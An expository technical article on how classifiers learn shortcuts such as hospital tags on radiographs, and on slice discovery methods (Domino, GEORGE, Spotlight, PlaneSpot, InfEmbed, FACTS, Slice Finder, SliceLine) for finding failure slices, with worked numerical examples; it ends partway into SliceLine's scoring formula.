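# Finding unknown shortcuts and failure slices in trained models

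## Unknown shortcuts and failure slices, and why test accuracy hides them

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "pneumonia" or "healthy" for an X-ray. Developers train one by adjusting a model until its answers match the labels on a large set of examples. They measure its accuracy on a test set, a part of the same data kept out of training. A model can do well in both training and testing by using any rule that gets the labels right, including rules the developers never had in mind. A *shortcut*, or *spurious feature*, is an input feature that predicts the label in the available data but has no proper connection to the task.

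Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected many of the early cases in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. One pneumonia detector did well on scans from the hospitals that supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, it could predict pneumonia reasonably well from the hospital alone. Researchers call correct predictions of this kind *Clever Hans behaviour*, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioners' faces.

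An ordinary test set usually won't reveal a shortcut, because it contains the same coincidences as the training set. Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network did very well on new images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around. The original task could be solved using shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and testing on similar images can't show which rule a network uses. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, add that developers also choose between versions of a model using data with the same correlations, so the score remains inflated after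 model selection.

Larger models still have this problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from a large set of questions about chest X-rays and trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on the remaining text. On the held-out test questions, it outscored every frontier model in the comparison (the most capable general models of the time, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro) and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. They also removed the images from six benchmarks and found that four frontier models kept, on average, 70–80% of their usual accuracy.

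These numbers show that the questions contain a shortcut, but not that a model ignores the X-ray when given one. *MedQA-MM* (2026) gives the same caution about a similar result, in which accuracy on medical image questions across 13 configurations of open models was 62.63% with the full input and 53.96% with the text alone.

### A feature the model uses, and inputs it gets wrong

A model can rely on a shortcut in the data heavily, slightly or not at all. *Reliance* on a feature is how much the model's output changes when we change that feature and hold all else fixed.

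Failures need their own vocabulary. A *slice* is a subset of the data whose members share some property, such as all the X-rays from one scanner. A *failure slice* is a slice on which the model does markedly worse than on the rest; some papers write "blindspot" or "error slice". Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, state the search problem formally. Take a classifier *f*, a set *D* of labelled images, and a performance measure *p* such as accuracy. Find the subsets *S* of *D* for which

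*p*(*f*, *S*) ≪ *p*(*f*, *D* ∖ *S*)

and whose members share a concept that a person can recognise. (*D* ∖ *S* is everything in *D* outside *S*.) A *slice discovery method* is an algorithm that takes *f* and *D* and returns a list of candidates for *S*.

The requirement that images in a slice share a concept is called *coherence*. Without it, we could group all the misclassified images into one slice. Accuracy on that slice would be 0%, which satisfies the inequality, but we would learn nothing about the model.

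A model that relies on a shortcut has failure slices where the shortcut doesn't match the label. The standard example is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which water birds mostly appear over water and land birds mostly over land. According to *CB-SLICE* (2026), this correlation creates two failure slices, land birds on water and water birds on land.

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 test radiographs of knees, half of them with arthritis. Some carry a printed hospital tag. For paperwork reasons, the tag matches the label in 950 images, meaning it is present with arthritis or absent without it. A model predicts arthritis from the tag alone.

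| Test images | Number | Answer of the tag-only model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis, with tag | 475 | Arthritis | 100% |
| Healthy, without tag | 475 | Healthy | 100% |
| Arthritis, without tag | 25 | Healthy | 0% |
| Healthy, with tag | 25 | Arthritis | 0% |

The model scores 95% overall and 0% on the other 50. A model that examines the bone instead and is right 90% of the time would score lower on this test set. But in a clinic that prints no tags and where half the patients are ill, as in the test set, the tag-only model would classify every patient as healthy and be right half the time.

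Real models mix shortcuts with valid evidence, so fewer errors reveal the shortcut. Suppose a model judges the bone correctly when the image is clear and falls back on the tag in the 40% of images that are unclear. It then gets only 20 of the 50 conflicting images wrong. Overall accuracy is 98%, accuracy on the conflicting images is 60%, and a method that searches for failure slices has 20 errors to work with.

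Failure slices can have causes other than shortcuts. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) simulates three causes in medical image classifiers: spurious correlations, slices too rare in the training data for the model to learn, and wrong labels. Someone who finds a failure slice therefore still has to work out whether a shortcut is behind it.

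### A shortcut that causes no test errors

If the tag instead agrees with the label in all 1,000 images, the tag-only model scores 100%. With no errors to cluster and no slice less accurate than any other, the formal search problem has no solution, even though the model is as useless as before in a clinic without tags.

A model that reads the bone perfectly would also score 100%, and the two models would give the same label to every image in *D*. Any method that uses only the errors on those images must therefore give the same result for both models, even with better clustering. To tell the models apart, someone has to add images where the tag and label don't match, edit the images, or examine the computation inside the network.

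In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images of simple shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on images where these cues disagreed, for instance by pairing the colour of one class with the shape of another. Three types of network all chose the label that matched the colour nearly 100% of the time. In two of the types, predictions matched the other cues no more often than chance.

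In a second experiment, on photographs of faces, networks relied on ethnicity more than on gender or age. But these three cues together did not explain the networks' perfect accuracy on images like those in the training set, so Scimeca and colleagues concluded that there was probably another, unlabelled shortcut.

The findings from auditing one model also may not apply to other models trained the same way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained models that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices at the start of training. The models performed equally well on held-out data but could still encode different shortcuts.

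### When nobody suspects the feature

Testing for the tag is routine if an engineer already suspects it. D'Amour and colleagues describe two tests. A stratified test splits the test set by the suspected feature and compares accuracy across the parts. A contrastive test changes the feature in individual inputs and checks whether the output changes. Only the contrastive test still works when tag and label agree in every image, because it detects reliance on the tag rather than failures. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) turned the contrastive test into a score in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, whose experiments included a hospital tag on radiographs. The score is the share of images assigned to some other class that the model moves to the tag's class once the tag is pasted in.

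For both tests, the engineer has to name a feature first. An engineer who has never thought about tags cannot split the images by them or paste them in, and probably has not recorded which images have one. Plumb and colleagues note that this applies to metadata in general, because a developer would have to anticipate all the relevant types of error to collect the relevant annotations. Looking at explanations for a few single predictions is also a weak safeguard. Delzer and Bender note that many inputs do not contain the shortcut, so their explanations can look sensible even when the model relies on the shortcut for other inputs.

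An unknown shortcut therefore has to be found in stages, and the stages fail in different ways.

1. **Propose.** A method produces candidates: a group of images with a high error rate, say, or a direction inside the network that strongly affects the output.
2. **Describe.** A person or a language model puts the candidate into words, such as "radiographs with a printed tag". A group of photographs of zebras beside people might get the description "zebras", which is too broad, or "people outdoors", which is wrong.
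3. **Confirm.** Someone tests the description on inputs that played no part in producing it.

People tend to skip the last step, and Plumb and colleagues show that this can badly mislead them. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of the images of zebras with people. A discovery method selects for errors, so it may return exactly the 10% that the classifier got wrong. Anyone who looks at that group will conclude that the classifier always fails on zebras with people, when it is right on 90% of them. Plumb and colleagues propose writing the hypothesis down, collecting a fresh sample of images that fit it, and measuring accuracy on that sample.

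Confirming a suspected shortcut also requires showing that the model relies on it. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, builds on the observation that a model may use only some of the attributes that correlate with the label. It first searches the data for correlated attributes, then uses causal analysis to determine which ones the model relies on.

### Why data alone cannot identify the spurious feature

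Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that, without further information or assumptions, no algorithm can use the inputs and labels to separate the proper features from the spurious ones.

Their example has images of digits with two features, shape and colour, and a label. The images come from two sources in equal parts, and nobody has recorded which image came from which source. In one possible world, shape matches the label 75% of the time in both sources, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other. Shape is then the stable feature, and a model that relies on colour will be unreliable when conditions change. In another, colour is the stable feature. It matches the label 85% of the time in both sources, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

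Pooling the sources makes the two worlds look identical. In each, shape and colour both match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of the images, only shape does in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. An algorithm given only these percentages must return the same answer in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. The general theorem shows that for essentially any such data set, another process generates the same data with different stable features.

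Lin and colleagues also tested this on images in which the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time. A method that infers each image's source scored 67.2% when shape was the stable feature but 17.8% when colour was, because it had a built-in preference for shape. A method that was told each image's source scored 66.4% when shape was stable and 84.7% when colour was.

Extra information can thus resolve the ambiguity, but often what is missing is a decision about the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that if the task were to sort the bird photographs by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. The strength of a correlation doesn't show whether it is spurious, since even a spurious correlation can be perfect. Adebayo and colleagues reach the same conclusion for medicine,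 where judging a signal to be spurious ultimately takes domain expertise. A discovery tool can report that a model relies on a tag, but someone with medical knowledge of knees has to judge that it shouldn't.

### Embeddings and planted shortcuts

Most tools that propose candidates need to measure how similar inputs are, and comparing raw pixels does this poorly. They instead use an *embedding*, which is a list of numbers that represents an input, arranged so that similar inputs lie close together. Every neural classifier computes an embedding before it produces its answer, and a tool can read it from the next-to-last layer.

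The other common source is a *vision-language model*, which learns from images and text together. The best known is CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021. It places pictures and phrases in the same space, so a tool can suggest a description for a group of photographs by measuring how close they lie to phrases such as "a zebra outdoors". (The term also covers models that answer questions about images.) The choice of embedding limits what a tool can find. If a small tag in the corner of a radiograph hardly changes the embedding, the images that carry it will not end up near each other.

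It is hard to tell whether a discovery tool works, because nobody has a full list of the shortcuts in a real model. If a tool finds nothing, the model may have no shortcuts or the tool may have missed them. Researchers therefore plant shortcuts themselves. They paste a tag onto the training images of one class, train a model on the altered dataset, check that the model relies on the tag, and then see whether the tool finds it. They can also plant failures, as Plumb and colleagues do in their benchmark SpotCheck by giving chosen kinds of training image the wrong label. Because the planted failures are known, researchers can measure a method's *discovery rate*, the fraction of planted failure slices it finds, and its *false discovery rate*, the fraction of its reported findings that are not real.

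How researchers plant a problem affects what the test can measure. One experiment in *A multimodal slice discovery framework* trains a classifier for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on data in which the absence of the disease correlates with visible support devices at a strength of 0.7. The researchers keep a model only if its accuracy differs by at least 10% between images with and without the devices. This is a sensible check that the planting worked, but it also excludes every shortcut that causes no test errors. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether failures that researchers induce with wrong labels resemble those that arise on their own.

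## Clustering a model's errors

If a shortcut causes errors on held-out data, the affected images should have something in common, and an algorithm can group them before anyone knows what it is. Most slice discovery methods do this in roughly the same way:

1. Run held-out examples through a network and keep the embedding of each. Training examples work badly here. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, point out that deep models fit their training data almost perfectly, so mistakes on it reveal little about mistakes on new data.
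2. Optionally, compress the embeddings, which often contain hundreds of numbers.
3. Group examples with similar embeddings, letting the model's errors influence the grouping.
4. Rank the groups so that the worst come first.
5. Show examples from the top groups to a person, who tries to work out what they share.

A method called Domino goes through all five steps, and most of the others are easiest to understand as changes to it.

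### Domino

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *DOMINO*, start with an embedding from a vision-language model, using CLIP for ordinary photographs. They trained similar models on chest X-rays and brain recordings paired with doctors' reports, because CLIP probably represents such data poorly. If an embedding has more than 256 numbers, they compress it to 128 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

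They then fit a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of hidden slices. It describes each slice *S*ⱼ by its share of the data, a Gaussian (a bell-shaped cloud with a centre and a spread) for the embeddings, the frequency of each true label, and the frequency of each predicted label. For images with embeddings *zᵢ*, labels *yᵢ* and predictions *ŷᵢ*, the fit maximises

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ *P*(*S*ⱼ) · *P*(*zᵢ* | *S*ⱼ) · *P*(*yᵢ* | *S*ⱼ)^γ · *P*(*ŷᵢ* | *S*ⱼ)^γ

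The fitting algorithm, expectation-maximisation, alternates between estimating how likely each image is to belong to each slice and adjusting the slices to fit those estimates.

The weight γ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. At γ = 0, the formula groups images by appearance alone. Eyuboglu and colleagues also considered a simpler way to include errors: attaching each image's loss (a number that is high when the model is confidently wrong) to its embedding and running ordinary clustering. This often missed the failing slices, probably because one extra number has little effect among the many in the embedding.

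When they started from clusters of the embeddings alone, the final slices mixed correct and incorrect predictions. So they start each slice from one cell of the *confusion matrix*, the table that counts each combination of true and predicted label.

Domino fits 25 slices and ranks them by the gap between label frequencies and prediction frequencies, Σ |*p̂* − *p*| over the classes. If every knee in a slice has arthritis and the model classifies 80% of them as healthy, the gap is |0.2 − 1| + |0.8 − 0| = 1.6, out of a possible 2. But a slice that is half missed arthritis and half false alarms has a gap of zero, even though every prediction in it is wrong, because its labels and predictions are both split evenly. The ranking therefore works only if different types of error fall into different slices.

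### How the weight changes the clusters

The trade-off appears in an invented example with 100 radiographs of arthritic knees, 50 from the front and 50 from the side. The model misses the arthritis in half of each group. The embedding is a single number, centred on 0 for front views and 10 for side views, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. We ask for two equal slices.

One option is to split the images by view, which gives each slice a spread of 1 but leaves its predictions half right and half wrong. The other is to split them by correctness. The predictions in each slice are then identical, but each slice contains both views, so its spread is √(5² + 1²) ≈ 5.10.

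All the labels are the same, so the label term drops out. Without the constants that both splits share, the average score per image is −ln(spread) plus γ times the average log-probability of the prediction. This is −0.69γ for the split by view and −1.63 for the split by correctness.

| γ | Split by view | Split by correctness | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.63 | View |
| 1 | −0.69 | −1.63 | View |
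| 3 | −2.08 | −1.63 | Correctness |
| 10 | −6.93 | −1.63 | Correctness |

The slices change at γ ≈ 2.35, but neither result is much use. Below that value, both slices have 50% accuracy, so there is no failure slice. Above it, one slice has 0% accuracy but mixes two kinds of picture that the model may get wrong for different reasons.

Allowing four slices solves this. They can separate the missed front views, the missed side views and the two correct groups, which scores −0.69 at any γ. The score is negative because each slice holds a quarter of the data instead of half. At γ = 10, this split still beats both two-slice options. So the right weight depends on the number of slices, and someone has to choose both without knowing how many failures there are.

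Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10 in their experiments. They advise users to lower it when the slices look incoherent and raise it when the model performs well on them. A real embedding has many more numbers than the one in this example, so differences in appearance can count for much more and the flip can happen at a much higher weight.

### Matching a slice to a phrase

Domino can also suggest a description of each slice from a bank of candidate phrases, using its text-and-image embedding. For a set of celebrity portraits, Eyuboglu and colleagues wrote thirty templates with blanks, used a language model to fill them in to make 100,000 phrases, and kept the 10,000 that the model scored as most natural. For X-rays, they drew 159,830 phrases from doctors' reports.

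Domino averages the embeddings of the images in a slice, weighting each image by how likely it is to belong. It then subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, which removes what all images of that class share. Without this step, a slice of unusual cars would probably be described only as "car". Finally, it returns the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result.

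Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* uses Domino to test how well a standard image classifier recognises cars. Two of the slices contained photos taken from inside a car and photos of racing cars. Both look like rare kinds of car photo that the model had not learned well, which is a real weakness but not a shortcut. Domino names clusters using a fixed bank of phrases, so it can't suggest a printed hospital tag if no phrase mentions one, even when the cluster is clean. Other ways of naming clusters don't use a fixed bank.

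### Searching within a class or across classes

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes GEORGE, a method that clusters the images of each class separately, using the audited classifier's own final embedding. Using that embedding makes sense because the classifier's answer depends only on it. If two kinds of image with the same label had the same distribution of embeddings, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. So if accuracy differs, the embeddings must differ too, and the larger the gap in accuracy, the easier the two kinds are to separate. In the paper's skin-lesion classifier, benign lesions photographed with a brightly coloured patch formed a separate group in the embedding from those without one, although the labels didn't record patches.

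GEORGE relies less on errors than Domino does. It compresses the embeddings with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep neighbouring points together, and clusters them. The model's accuracy on each cluster then shows where it is weak. Sohoni and colleagues also offer an alternative input, the part of the embedding that runs across the classifier's decision boundary, because slices with very different losses separate best along it.

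d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, don't divide the data into clusters at all. They look for one region of the embedding space where the average loss is as high as possible. Each image gets a weight that is 1 at the centre *μ* of the region and falls to 0 at its edge:

*kᵢ* = max(1 − τ‖*xᵢ* − *μ*‖², 0)

Here *xᵢ* is the embedding of the image, and τ controls how narrow the region is. Spotlight adjusts *μ* and τ to maximise the weighted average loss, Σ *kᵢℓᵢ* / Σ *kᵢ*, while keeping the total weight Σ *kᵢ* above a minimum *S*. Without the minimum, the region could shrink to the single image with the highest loss. The search starts with a region that covers the whole dataset and gradually narrows it. To find a second region, Spotlight reduces the loss of images it has already covered and runs again.

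Spotlight can find a failure that spans several classes, which GEORGE can't. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it found a group of photographs of people at work, where the right label might be the person, the task or some other object. On a model that rates Amazon reviews as positive or negative, it found a group of reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently rated negative because it had been trained only on English. Sorting the reviews by loss alone would have been much less useful, since those with the highest losses were almost all mislabelled.

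But searching across classes can also hide a shortcut. d'Eon and colleagues warn that a Waterbirds model that has learned to recognise land and water would have an embedding that mostly represents backgrounds, so Spotlight could do little to separate the types of bird. Suppose the embedding of the tag-only knee model described earlier records only whether there is a tag. The tagged region holds 475 arthritic knees, all classified correctly, and 25 healthy ones, all misclassified, for an error rate of 5%. The untagged region has the same error rate, so Spotlight has no region of higher error to find. If we look only at healthy knees, though, the 25 with a tag form a cluster with 0% accuracy.

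Domino gets a similar benefit from its label and prediction terms. On photographs with planted correlations, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that splitting the images by confusion matrix cell beat their own mixture model. This makes sense for the tag-only model, where the missed cases and the false alarms are exactly the two failure slices. The person looking at these slices still has to notice that the tag is what matters.

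### Which embedding to use

Eyuboglu and colleagues compared embeddings while keeping Domino's clustering step fixed. They measured precision-at-10, the share of the top ten images in a returned slice that belong to the planted slice. With simulated classifiers on ordinary photographs, CLIP scored 0.57. That was 9 percentage points above BiT, an embedding trained on images alone, and 23 points above an untrained network.

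Adding text gave no advantage with classifiers that Eyuboglu and colleagues had actually trained. CLIP and BiT did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own embedding by nearly 15 points. But the gap between CLIP and the classifier's embedding was much smaller for slices caused by spurious correlations. Eyuboglu and colleagues explain that a model relying on a correlated feature will probably have that feature in its embedding. Sohoni and colleagues' argument supports the same conclusion. So the classifier's own embedding is a better choice for finding shortcuts than its average score suggests.

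Another weakness of an outside embedding is that it captures the features that mattered in its own training, which may have little to do with the audited model. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, object that relying on CLIP limits a method to the kinds of data CLIP can handle. Plumb and colleagues found that the two methods using an outside model's embedding were more sensitive to which features defined a planted failure than the two using the classifier's own embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues worry that embeddings trained on web data carry social biases, and ask whether a tool built on them might overlook failures on some groups of people.

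In either case, clustering can miss small features if the embedding summarises the whole image. *RaVL* (2024), a method for fine-tuned vision-language models, clusters the embeddings of image regions instead. A region that contains little except a hospital tag should have an embedding similar to those of tag regions in other radiographs, even when the knees differ. Clusters of regions are candidate features, not failure slices, so the next step is to connect them to the model's errors.

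### A flat map, and the influence of training examples

Domino weights its error information because that information would otherwise have little influence next to a 128-number embedding. PlaneSpot, by Plumb and colleagues, reduces this imbalance by using a much shorter embedding. Working on one class at a time, it uses scvis to reduce the classifier's embedding to two dimensions, then scales both coordinates to run from 0 to 1. It adds a third coordinate, the model's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight *w*, which still has to be chosen. It then fits a Gaussian mixture to these three numbers.

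PlaneSpot ranks clusters by their error rate times their number of errors. A cluster of 10 images with 8 errors scores 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, while a cluster of 100 images with 30 errors scores 0.3 × 30 = 9 and comes first. Domino's gap would put the smaller cluster first because it doesn't account for cluster size.

A flat map also lets a person look for clusters by eye. Plumb and colleagues examined maps of several large datasets and found that some failures known from earlier work separated from the rest. But many of these groups were small or oddly shaped, so a standard clustering algorithm would probably miss them.

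Wang and colleagues take a different approach in InfEmbed. They want the errors in a slice to be "wrong for the same reason", and they define the reason through the training data. For each test image, they estimate how much its loss would change if they removed a given training image and retrained the model. An influence function approximates this without any retraining:

*I*(*z*′, *z*) = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

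Here *z*′ is the training example, *z* is the test example, ∇*L* is the gradient (the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest), and *H* describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. Two test images belong in the same cluster if the same training images help and harm the model's predictions on them.

Listing every influence would take one number per training image. InfEmbed compresses the list into an embedding of about 100 numbers, so that the dot product of a training embedding and a test embedding gives the estimated influence. It then clusters the embeddings with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest of *K* centres and updates the centres until they stop moving.

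This removes the need for a weight like γ. If we consider only the classifier's last layer, the similarity of two test images is

(*y* − *p*)·(*y*′ − *p*′) × *x*·*x*′

where *y* is the true label written as ones and zeros, *p* is the list of predicted probabilities, and *x* is the classifier's embedding. Suppose two arthritic knees have embeddings with a dot product of 1, and the model gives each a 10% chance of arthritis. Then *y* − *p* is (0.9, −0.9) for both, and their similarity is 1.62. Replace one with an arthritic knee that the model gets right with 90% confidence, and the similarity falls to 0.18. Replace it with a healthy knee that the model confidently calls arthritic, and it becomes −1.62. The formula pulls errors of the same type together and pushes opposite errors apart.

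InfEmbed can also list the training images that most harm the model's performance on a slice, which Wang and colleagues call the slice's opponents. In one experiment, they put a tag, stripe or blur on every training X-ray of one age group and left the test images unmarked. In each case, the worst slice InfEmbed found came from that age group, and about 80% of its opponents were marked training images. A person looking only at the slice could not have seen the mark. The opponents narrow the search, but the user still has to work out which of their features caused the errors.

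### Making the shortcut stronger first

The methods so far depend on the errors that the audited model makes. A model that uses a shortcut only in difficult cases makes few errors. The knee model, for example, got only 20 of its 50 conflicting images wrong. In *FACTS*, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) get more errors by training a new model to rely on the shortcut as heavily as possible.

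They do this with strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that forces the network to learn a simple rule. If the shortcut is easier to learn than the real task, the simple rule will be the shortcut. They try a range of penalty strengths and keep the model whose probability for the correct answer varies most within each class. A model that gives every correct answer a probability of 0.9 has a variance of zero. One that relies on a tag gives some images a probability near 1 and others near 0, so its variance is higher.

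FACTS then fits a mixture model to each class. Like Domino's, it uses CLIP embeddings to keep the slices coherent, but it replaces the original predictions with the new model's outputs, weighted by α. It has no label term because all the images in a class have the same label.

The drawback is that these slices describe the new model's errors. They show that the data contain an easy rule, and they identify the images that break it. The original model may have ignored that rule, so its reliance on the rule needs a separate test. The method also needs some images that break the rule, and it can amplify something other than the shortcut if the shortcut is harder to learn than the task.

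### A different measure of coherence

Most of these methods treat a coherent slice as a compact cluster in the embedding space. Yu and colleagues argue that images of one concept may instead lie along a curved surface, where two images can be far apart even though a chain of close neighbours connects them. They link each image to its *k* nearest neighbours and define the *manifold compactness* of a slice as the number of links that stay inside it, divided by the number of images in it. If a slice has 50 images with 10 links each, and 300 of those 500 links lead to other images in the slice, its compactness is 6.

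They compared compactness with variance on the celebrity portraits. Blond men are a narrower group than blond people, so their embeddings should vary less, but the variance rose from 36.2 for blond people to 39.6 for blond men. Compactness increased every time they narrowed a group.

Their algorithm gives each image a weight *wᵢ* between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ *wᵢℓᵢ* + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ *wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ*

where *ℓᵢ* is the loss and *qᵢⱼ* is 1 if image *j* is one of the nearest neighbours of image *i* and 0 otherwise. The weights can add up to no more than a chosen fraction of the dataset. λ now sets the balance between error and similarity, much as γ does in Domino. Since the method needs only losses, it also works on tasks other than classification. On a system that detects objects in driving scenes, it found slices of pedestrians and traffic lights photographed at night.

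Yu and colleagues also use compactness to compare their method with others, which favours theirs because it is designed to maximise compactness. Their results on benchmark models with planted failures are more convincing, because ranking the four tested methods by compactness gave nearly the same order as scoring them against the planted failures. However, the neighbour links come from a pre-trained embedding, so they can't reflect features the embedding doesn't capture.

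### How many groups, and which failures get merged

Every method needs some way to decide how many groups to form or how large they should be.

| Method | What it groups | How it sets the number or size of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | Whole images, by CLIP-style embedding, label and prediction | 25 slices, of which it returns the top-ranked |
| GEORGE | Images of one class, by the classifier's embedding | Silhouette score, followed by a finer split to catch small clusters |
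| Spotlight | One high-loss region at a time | The user sets a minimum size and decides how often to repeat |
| PlaneSpot | Images of one class, by map position and confidence | Bayesian information criterion |
| InfEmbed | Images, by the training examples that influence them | The user picks *K*, or sets limits on accuracy and size |
| FACTS | Images of one class, by CLIP embedding and the amplified model's outputs | A number set in advance for each class |
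| RaVL | Image regions | Silhouette score, trying two to five times the number of classes |
| Manifold compactness | Images linked to their nearest neighbours | The user sets the size of the slice and repeats for more |

The Silhouette score compares how close each point is to its own cluster and to the next nearest one. The Bayesian information criterion rewards a good fit and penalises extra clusters. Both are sensible measures of how the data clump together, but neither shows how many causes of failure there are, because radiographs might clump by view or knee size regardless of which errors the model makes.

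If there are too few clusters, small groups of errors get merged into larger ones. Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering missed small clusters even when they were well separated, and these were often the rare ones that the model classified badly. Using too many clusters produces some that are meaningless and make the model's worst-case accuracy look lower than it is. Their method, GEORGE, therefore splits its clusters further and then filters out the meaningless ones.

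Plumb and colleagues tested Domino, Spotlight, PlaneSpot and an older method, Barlow, and found that a significant share of the methods' failures came from merging several planted failures into one reported slice. This can make a shortcut very hard to recognize. If a slice mixes radiographs without a tag and blurred radiographs, a person has to notice that it has two explanations, and a phrase matched to the slice's average may fit neither.

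Tuning is hard because a user normally can't check which setting finds the true failures. Plumb and colleagues also found that two minimum sizes for Spotlight did about equally well on average but differed in how well they found broad and narrow failures. One model can have both kinds, so there may be no single best setting.

InfEmbed instead lets the user set a minimum size and a maximum accuracy for a slice, such as 25 images and 40%. It keeps splitting clusters until it finds one that meets both thresholds. On 5,000 ImageNet test images, this produced 25 slices containing 954 images in total, with an overall accuracy of 34.9%. The thresholds are easier to understand than *K*, but they don't show whether the errors in each slice share one cause.

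### Errors that look alike but have different causes

Visual similarity is an unreliable guide to whether images fail for the same reason. Wang and colleagues found an ImageNet slice that combined vine snakes with analogue clocks, which a person would probably have dismissed as incoherent. The slice's opponents, meaning the training examples that increase the model's loss on it, all contained a clock hand, which the classifier apparently confuses with a snake.

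In a dataset of news articles, InfEmbed found nine slices on which the model's accuracy was at most 10%. One contained 45 business stories that the model had classified as world news (0% accuracy), perhaps because they mentioned countries, which could well be a shortcut. Another contained 139 articles about companies such as Google and Intel. Most were labelled as science and technology, but the model classified nearly all of them as business (3% accuracy). Wang and colleagues suspected that the model was right and the labels were wrong. Accuracy alone could not distinguish the possible shortcut from the suspected label errors.

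Even when the images in a slice share an obvious visual feature, the cause of the errors can remain unclear. Yu and colleagues' method found a slice of chest X-rays from healthy patients that a model often called ill, and the sampled images were all taken from the left side. The model might treat the side view as a sign of illness, or it might be less accurate on side views in general. To find out, someone would have to compare the model's predictions for ill and healthy patients in the same view, or change the suspected feature directly.

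The person looking at the slice may also not know enough to recognise what its members share. When d'Eon and colleagues ran Spotlight on pneumonia X-rays, they noticed a group of images with the letter "R" printed at the side. Anyone could see the letter, and it also stood out among the highest-loss images. They had no training in radiology, and could not tell what the images in some other groups had in common, if anything.

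## Searching combinations of named attributes

An algorithm can search combinations of named attributes for high error once every example has a value for each attribute, such as the view or whether the image is blurred. A slice found this way is already defined by its attributes, such as "side view and blurred", whereas clustering groups the errors first and names the groups afterwards. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) calls the attribute search "tag-then-slice" and clustering "slice-then-tag".

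The number of combinations makes the search difficult. Twenty yes/no attributes give 40 slices with one condition, 760 with two (190 pairs × 4 combinations of answers) and 9,120 with three (1,140 triples × 8), or 9,920 in total. With no limit on the number of conditions, there are 3²⁰ − 1 slices, about 3.5 billion, because each attribute can be yes, no or left out. Slices also shrink quickly as conditions are added. If every attribute splits 1,000 images in half independently of the others, a slice with three conditions holds about 125 images and one with six holds about 16.

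### Slice Finder

Tables of records are the easiest case because their columns already have names. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe a tool for tables called Slice Finder. It cuts numerical columns into ranges, such as ages 20 to 30, and arranges the slices in a *lattice*. Each slice sits below the broader slices that we get by dropping one of its conditions, so "healthy with tag" sits below both "healthy" and "with tag". The search works downwards:

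1. Take every slice with one condition.
2. Keep those whose *effect size* reaches a threshold chosen by the user.
3. Sort these with the largest slices first, and test whether chance could explain each one's higher loss.
4. Report the slices that pass. Add a condition to those that failed either check, skip any new slice that lies inside a reported one, and repeat until there are enough slices.

The effect size compares a slice *S* with the rest of the data, *S*′:

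φ = √2 · (ψ(*S*) − ψ(*S*′)) / √(σ²(*S*) + σ²(*S*′))

Here ψ is the average loss and σ² is the variance of the losses. A value of 1 means the two groups' average losses differ by about one standard deviation. The search needs both checks because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a very large slice.

Chung and colleagues tried this on census records, with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The first slice was 14,065 married people, with an effect size of 0.58. The next two were husbands (12,463 people) and wives (1,406), who together are largely the same people as in the first slice. Step 4 skips a slice only if it adds conditions to one already reported, so it doesn't skip slices that overlap because two columns mean nearly the same thing.

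Stopping at the broadest bad slice can also hide a shortcut. If healthy knees as a group passed both checks only because of the tagged ones, Slice Finder would report "healthy" and never test "healthy with tag". *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) objects more generally that this stopping rule might hide the slices with the largest errors.

Slice Finder can also use a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data on whichever condition best separates correct predictions from errors. The tree puts each example in exactly one group, so it can't return overlapping slices, and its groups can become tiny. On the census data, its second slice held seven people and took four conditions to define.

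### SliceLine's score and pruning rule

SliceLine searches the same kind of lattice but ranks all slices by one score:

score(*S*) = α(*e*ₛ / *e* − 1) − (1 − α)(*n* / |*S*| − 1)

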